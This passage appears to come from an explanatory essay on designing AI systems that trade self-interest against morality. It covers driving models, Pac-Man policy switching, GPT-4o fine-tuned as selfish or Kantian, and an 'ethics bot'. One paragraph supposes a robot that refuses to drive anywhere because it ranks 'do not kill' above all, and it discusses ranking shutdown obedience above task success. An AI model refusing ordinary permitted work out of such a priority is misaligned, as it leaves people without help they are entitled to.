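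Later researchers kept the angle but changed how they estimated it. *SocialTraj* (2025) uses inverse reinforcement learning to estimate it from a driver's observed path. *Socially-Aware Autonomous Driving* (2025) lets each driver's angle vary over time, but only between 0° and 90°, which rules out competitive drivers.

### Thresholds and switches

In 2018 Andrea Loreggia, Nicholas Mattei, Francesca Rossi and Brent Venable proposed a rule that needs no weights. As Rossi and Mattei (2018) describe it in *Building Ethically Bounded AI*, the program stores a person's preferences and a set of ethical principles as two separate rankings, each written as conditional rules such as "if the car is a convertible, red is better than blue". If the distance between the rankings is below a threshold, the program follows the preferences. Otherwise, it goes down the preference ranking until it finds an option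 within a second threshold of what the principles recommend.

In a simplified version, the distance is the number of pairs of options that the two rankings put in opposite orders, and both thresholds are 1. Suppose the resident with a free Saturday ranks the options kitchen, river, lawn by preference and river, kitchen, lawn by principle. The rankings differ on only one pair, so the program recommends painting the kitchen. Now suppose the rankings are kitchen, lawn, river by preference and river, lawn, kitchen by principle. They differ on all three pairs, so the program recommends the most preferred option that is at most one place from the top by principle, which is mowing the lawn.

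In both cases preference ranks the kitchen above the river and principle ranks the river above the kitchen. The program accepts the kitchen in the first case and excludes it in the second only because the lawn's rank has changed. This violates Arrow's independence condition, which allows the rule to work from rankings alone. The rule also treats a small wrong and a serious one alike if each is one place below the top. Rossi and Mattei describe the method but don't report how well it matches the compromises people make for themselves.

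In *Interpretable Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning through Policy Orchestration* (2018), Ritesh Noothigattu and colleagues instead built an agent that switches between two policies, or rules for choosing moves. The agent plays Pac-Man, a video game in which the player eats dots in a maze while ghosts chase them. It gets 10 points for a dot, 500 for clearing the maze and 200 for eating a ghost that is temporarily scared, and loses 500 for running into any other ghost. The first policy is trained only to score points. For the second, the program infers a reward function from demonstrations of the game played without eating ghosts, then learns to maximise it.

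At each step, a third program chooses which of the two policies makes the move, based partly on the distance to the nearest scared ghost. This program learns from a weighted sum of the game's points and the inferred reward, so it is trained to serve a single function, much as one would expect from Isaac's argument. By changing the weight, the researchers could make the agent leave the ghosts alone or score more points.

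The switch still differs from a weighted sum, because it can only choose between the two policies' top-ranked moves. Suppose that going left brings 200 points but breaks the rule, for a rule score of −300. Going right scores 0 on both. Going straight on brings 50 points but passes near a ghost, for a rule score of −10. With equal weights, going straight on has the highest total, at 40, but the agent can't take it because one policy goes left and the other goes right. The advantage of the switch is that anyone watching can see which policy made each move.

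The film recommender that preceded the Pac-Man agent had a more useful purpose. It learned what a child liked from ratings and what the child was allowed to watch from a parent's examples, as Rossi and Mattei explain. The Pac-Man agent remains a standard illustration, but *Metanormative Theory for RL-Based Moral Agents* (2026) questions whether its second policy should be called ethical. The policy imitates players who avoid eating ghosts, and it would be the same if their reasons for avoiding them were not moral.

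### One model trained to be selfish and another to be moral

More recent work starts from language models, which already have their own patterns of behaviour in economic games. In *Aligning Large Language Model Agents with Rational and Moral Preferences*, Lu, Dhanda and colleagues (2026) trained two versions of GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024. They trained one to maximise its own expected payoff and the other to act as homo moralis with k at 0.5, halfway between pure self-interest and pure Kantian morality. The rule for trading self-interest against morality is thus a fixed weight in the second version, while the first needs no such rule because its only objective is its own payoff.

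Each version learned from 400 examples of a prisoner's dilemma in which the second player sees the first player's move. Every example had different payoffs and a step-by-step calculation of the best strategy. The researchers chose most of the examples so that other motives, such as altruism or a dislike of inequality, would have led to a different answer. They then had both versions play the 18 games that Van Leeuwen and Alger had used with people.

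| | People | GPT-4o | Selfish version | Moral version |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prisoner's dilemma: cooperates when moving first | 30% | 97% | 100% | 98% |
| Prisoner's dilemma: returns cooperation | 31% | 98% | 0% | 89% |
| Trust game: shares after the other invests | 33% | 95% | 55% | 88% |
| Ultimatum game: accepts an unequal split | 91% | 92% | 56% | 49% |

The training clearly worked for the second move of the prisoner's dilemma, where the selfish version never returned cooperation and the moral version usually did. Before training, the model had cooperated at high rates whether it was told to be selfish or Kantian. The starting model also matters a great deal, since two small OpenAI reasoning models, o3-mini and o4-mini, almost never cooperated even without special training.

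Outside that second move, the versions often did not follow their own utility functions. The selfish version shared in more than half of the trust games, although keeping everything always earned it more. In the most unequal ultimatum game, it rejected 15 points every time and got 10 instead. The moral version nearly always rejected the 15 points too, and it always proposed equal splits. Yet Lu and colleagues explain that a Kantian player of this kind should propose the unequal split and accept any offer.

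They also fitted Van Leeuwen and Alger's function to the two versions' choices. The selfish version had a k of 0.17 instead of 0, and the moral version 0.41 instead of 0.5. Both versions' choices still showed an aversion to being ahead, with a β of 0.22 and 0.44 respectively, though neither had been trained to show one. The original GPT-4o had a β of 0.61, so the training seems to have weakened this aversion without removing it.

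### Driverless cars and prices

Lu and colleagues next tested the two versions on driverless cars. They prompted each one to imagine riding with either a family member or a coworker in a car that had to kill its passengers or 20 pedestrians. The table shows ratings, out of 100, of willingness to buy a car that would save the larger number of people and one that would protect its passengers. The human ratings come from an earlier study.

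| | People | GPT-4o | Selfish version | Moral version |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Saves more lives, family member on board | 27 | 66 | 20 | 66 |
| Saves more lives, coworker on board | 37 | 71 | 88 | 67 |
| Protects passengers, family member on board | 46 | 14 | 0 | 7 |
| Protects passengers, coworker on board | 41 | 21 | 1 | 2 |

Lu and colleagues interpret the selfish version's drop from 88 to 20 as self-interest responding to higher personal stakes. But the buyer is in the car in both cases, and a self-interested buyer should want the protective car, which this version rejected almost completely. The answers behind its average of 20 also varied as much as answers with that average can, so nearly all of them must have been 0 or 100. The moral version was steady, as the researchers say, but its answers about the life-saving car were also close to those of the untrained model.

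The last test was a market with two sellers who set prices over 300 rounds. If each seller does the best it can given the other's price, both charge 1.47. A monopolist would charge 1.93. The researchers ran each pairing three times with instructions that stressed long-run profit and three times with instructions that encouraged undercutting.

| Average price at the end | GPT-4o | Selfish version | Moral version |
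|---|---|---|---|
| Long-run profit | 1.84 | 1.73 | 1.64 |
| Undercutting | 1.53 | 1.48 | 1.44 |

The moral version charged the least under both instructions, which Lu and colleagues consider consistent with Kantian preferences. But the formula predicts that moral sellers will charge more than selfish ones. A seller with a positive k gives some weight to the profit it would make if its rival charged the same price, and that profit is highest at the monopoly price. With the experiment's demand curve and k at 0.5, two such sellers would settle at about 1.71, compared with 1.47 for selfish sellers. A G that included the customers would lead to low prices, but homo moralis's payoff in this market is only its own profit.

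So the moral version may have learned something vaguer than its utility function, such as a tendency to choose whatever looks fair. Customers might prefer that, but a designer who used the formula to predict the model's behavior in a new setting would have got the direction wrong.

### Two utilities with no exchange rate

Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon (2025), in *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities*, propose a learner that, unlike all of these designs, leaves some conflicts open. It assumes that a person comparing two options rejects one only if the other is better on both of the person's utilities. Otherwise the person may keep both options.

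In one example, a simulated person has two hidden utility functions. Option A scores 7.25 and 1.79 on them, B scores 9.47 and 3.05, and C scores 9.10 and 8.88. Offered A and B, the person keeps only B, which scores higher on both functions. Offered B and C, the person keeps both, because B scores higher on the first function and C on the second. From 100 choices of this kind, the program recovered the shape of both functions.

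The method recovered only the order in which each function ranks the options, since stretching either function would leave every choice the same. It also treats the two functions alike, so the choices don't show which one is moral. A designer who wanted to call one of them G would need other evidence, such as the person's own account of what is right.

This is close to Etzioni's view that pleasure and morality can't be reduced to each other, but it leaves the person to balance the two each time. It fits the case of the man who can't decide between a job abroad and staying with his sick mother. A program that helps him could rule out a worse job in the same foreign city, but it would have to ask him about the remaining options.

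Most systems that learn from human ratings don't allow the answer "I can't compare these". To show what happens when people have to choose anyway, Benavoli and colleagues suppose that a person adds the two utilities with a weight that varies a little from one choice to the next. For example, the weight might average one half, with a standard deviation of about 0.1, and the person might face three pairs of options in which the first option is better by 1 on average.

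| Advantage of the first option on each utility | How often the person picks it |
|---|---|
| +1 and +1 | always |
| +6 and −4 | about 84% |
| +11 and −9 | about 69% |

A learner that uses the softmax rule with a single β predicts the same reliability for all three pairs, so it will interpret conflict as carelessness. Benavoli and colleagues worry about this because, in their model, a machine never defers to someone if it is certain what they want and expects them to make mistakes. If people can decline to compare options, an otherwise rational person no longer looks careless, and deferring to them is never worse than not deferring. But two functions are harder to estimate than one, so the machine would have to ask people about their preferences more often.

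They use an absolute priority only to get a machine to shut down when told to. They rank obedience above any amount of task success because the gains from disobeying could add up over many tasks and outweigh even a large bonus for obeying. They accept that this works less well for vaguer duties. A robot that put "do not kill" above everything else might refuse to drive anywhere, since any journey carries some risk of killing someone.

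### After letting one car in

None of these systems uses Margolis's rule, under which the weight depends on what a person has already given. The re-estimated angle in the driving models comes closest, but it is estimated from the driver's latest movements, not from past favours. *Learning social norms enhances compatibility in dynamic human-AI coordination* (2026) likewise computes the angle at each moment from how the two parties are moving.

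Merging traffic could show the difference. Many drivers let one car in ahead of them and then close the gap to the next. If both cars would gain equally, a constant angle implies that a driver lets in both or neither. A program that re-estimates the angle after the first favour would infer that the driver is generous and predict a second. Only a fair-share learner would predict that the driver closes the gap, because it would track the total delay the driver had accepted for others and lower the weight on others as that total grew.

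A driver who lets in exactly one car may be following the custom of taking turns rather than the fair-share rule. A researcher could test this by looking at drivers who had given way somewhere else a minute earlier. Under the custom they would still let one car in at the merge, but under the fair-share rule they should be less willing to. People who have just given money mostly don't give less the next time, which casts some doubt on the rule, so a designer should run this test before building it into a car.

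### The ethics bot

Etzioni returned to moral preferences late in life, with his son Oren, a computer scientist. In *Incorporating Ethics into Artificial Intelligence*, Etzioni and Etzioni (2017) doubted that anyone could teach machines ethics and saw little need to. The law already settles many of the moral questions that driverless cars raise, such as whether to stop at a stop sign. For the rest, they proposed an "ethics bot", a program that would work out its owner's moral preferences and instruct the owner's machines to follow them.

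The bot would go through thousands of records of its owner's activity online and on her devices. If it found that she bought recycled paper, drove a hybrid and gave to an environmental charity, it would conclude that she cared about the environment and have her car buy cleaner fuel and turn off the engine at stops. The proposal cites the Nest thermostat as a simple working example. It observes a household for a week, learns what temperatures people choose, and saves energy when nobody is home.

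They knew the main objection to learning morals from behaviour, because they had raised it themselves against cars that would copy other drivers. Watching people, they wrote, shows a machine "not … what is ethical, but what is common", so the cars might learn to tailgate. They answered that the bot would deal only with choices that society had left to individuals. An owner who speeds past schools could not pass the habit on to her car, because speeding is illegal.

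This answers the worry about bad behaviour but leaves another. In Etzioni's theory, people balance pleasure against morality, so a record of their behaviour shows where they struck the balance but not what pleasure or morality alone would have led them to do. Suppose a woman would be most comfortable at 22°C but keeps her house at 19°C for the sake of the climate. Let her discomfort be the square of the number of degrees below 22, and let each extra degree of heating add 6 units of guilt. At 19°C the two balance, because one more degree would reduce her discomfort by about as much as it would increase her guilt.

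If her electricity then becomes two thirds cleaner, each degree should trouble her by only 2 units, and the balance moves to 21°C. A thermostat that has learned "she likes 19" will keep her colder than her comfort or her conscience requires. Her neighbour also keeps his house at 19°C, but he does it to save money and would not change the setting unless the price changed. A thermostat could not distinguish their motives from a week of temperatures, but it might from several years of records if the electricity became cleaner at some times and cheaper at others.

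The same problem affects the hybrid car, which is also cheap to run and may impress the neighbours. The survey about driverless cars suggests how far conduct can be from judgement. On a scale from 0 (the car should protect its passengers) to 100 (it should save more lives), people gave a rating of 60 when a family member was on board, but they were more willing to buy the protective car. A bot that used only their purchases would infer that they wanted protection, and one that used only their answers would infer that they leaned towards saving more lives. Both inferences would be partly right, but detecting the conflict would require both purchases and answers.

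An ethics bot could therefore learn more by asking questions as well as collecting records. It could ask the woman what temperature she thinks people ought to keep, compare her answer with what she does, and check with her when her electricity supply changes. This is roughly Capraro and Perc's method, and it has the same weakness, which is that people may adjust their principles to fit what they want to do.

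### Should designers use two functions?

The best argument for a separate G is that a designer or user can inspect and change it. Rossi and Mattei wanted to keep preferences and principles distinct so that people could measure how far apart the two were and decide how to combine them.

In the film recommender, suppose a child would rate a horror film 9 and a cartoon 6, and the parent's examples give the horror film a score of −5 and the cartoon 0. With a weight of 1 on the parent's score, the cartoon wins by 6 to 4. When the child is older, the parent can halve the weight, and the horror film wins by 6.5 to 6. A program that had stored only the combined scores would need new examples, because the horror film's score of 4 could not be separated into the child's taste and the parent's rule.

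The argument against is that the designer may divide the motives in the wrong place. Tian, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *SocialDriveGen*, make two criticisms of describing drivers with one angle. It can't distinguish a selfish driver, who cares about their own safety and nobody else's, from a reckless one, who cares little about either. It also assumes that drivers care about everything other drivers want, when they usually can't see where the others are trying to go. Tian and colleagues therefore let drivers care only about others' safety and comfort, and add a second number for how much safety and comfort matter compared with getting somewhere:

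R = λ × [cos(φ) × own safety and comfort + sin(φ) × others' safety and comfort] + progress towards own goal

A reckless driver has a low λ, whatever the angle. They use the formula to create varied traffic for simulations, not to learn about real drivers, so they have not shown that their division is the right one. But their second criticism matters in practice. Suppose a driver cares as much about other people's safety as about her own, but not at all about whether other people are late. Her behavior in near-collisions would suggest an angle of 45°, and her behavior in traffic jams would suggest 0°. A car that had learned her angle from near-collisions would expect her to make room in a jam, and would pull out into a gap that she was about to close.

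Having a separate G also lets someone turn it up, which makes any mistakes in it more serious. The kitchen robot, for example, would have blocked its partner more firmly the "kinder" its designer made it. A single function fitted to the same behaviour might contain the same mistake, but nobody could amplify it by turning up G.

Learning two functions is easier when the designer has separate evidence about each. The film recommender learns taste from the child and the rule from the parent, so a mistake about one need not affect the other. The driving program also has a fairly easy task, because it learns from recorded traffic what drivers generally want and then has only one number to estimate for the driver in front of it. The ethics bot has the hardest task, since it would have to infer both comfort and conscience from the same thermostat readings. In that case, a single function that predicts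 the temperature may be safer, as long as nobody mistakes it for the owner's values.

Separate evidence can create a problem because it often comes from someone other than the chooser. Margolis's G belongs to the chooser, but the parent's rule is the parent's opinion, and the principles in a commercial system would probably be the company's. Rossi and Mattei ask who should decide these principles, and point out that they differ between cultures and change over time. If the company writes G, a customer who increases its weight to make the machine more ethical will get more of the company's ethics, which may not match the customer's.
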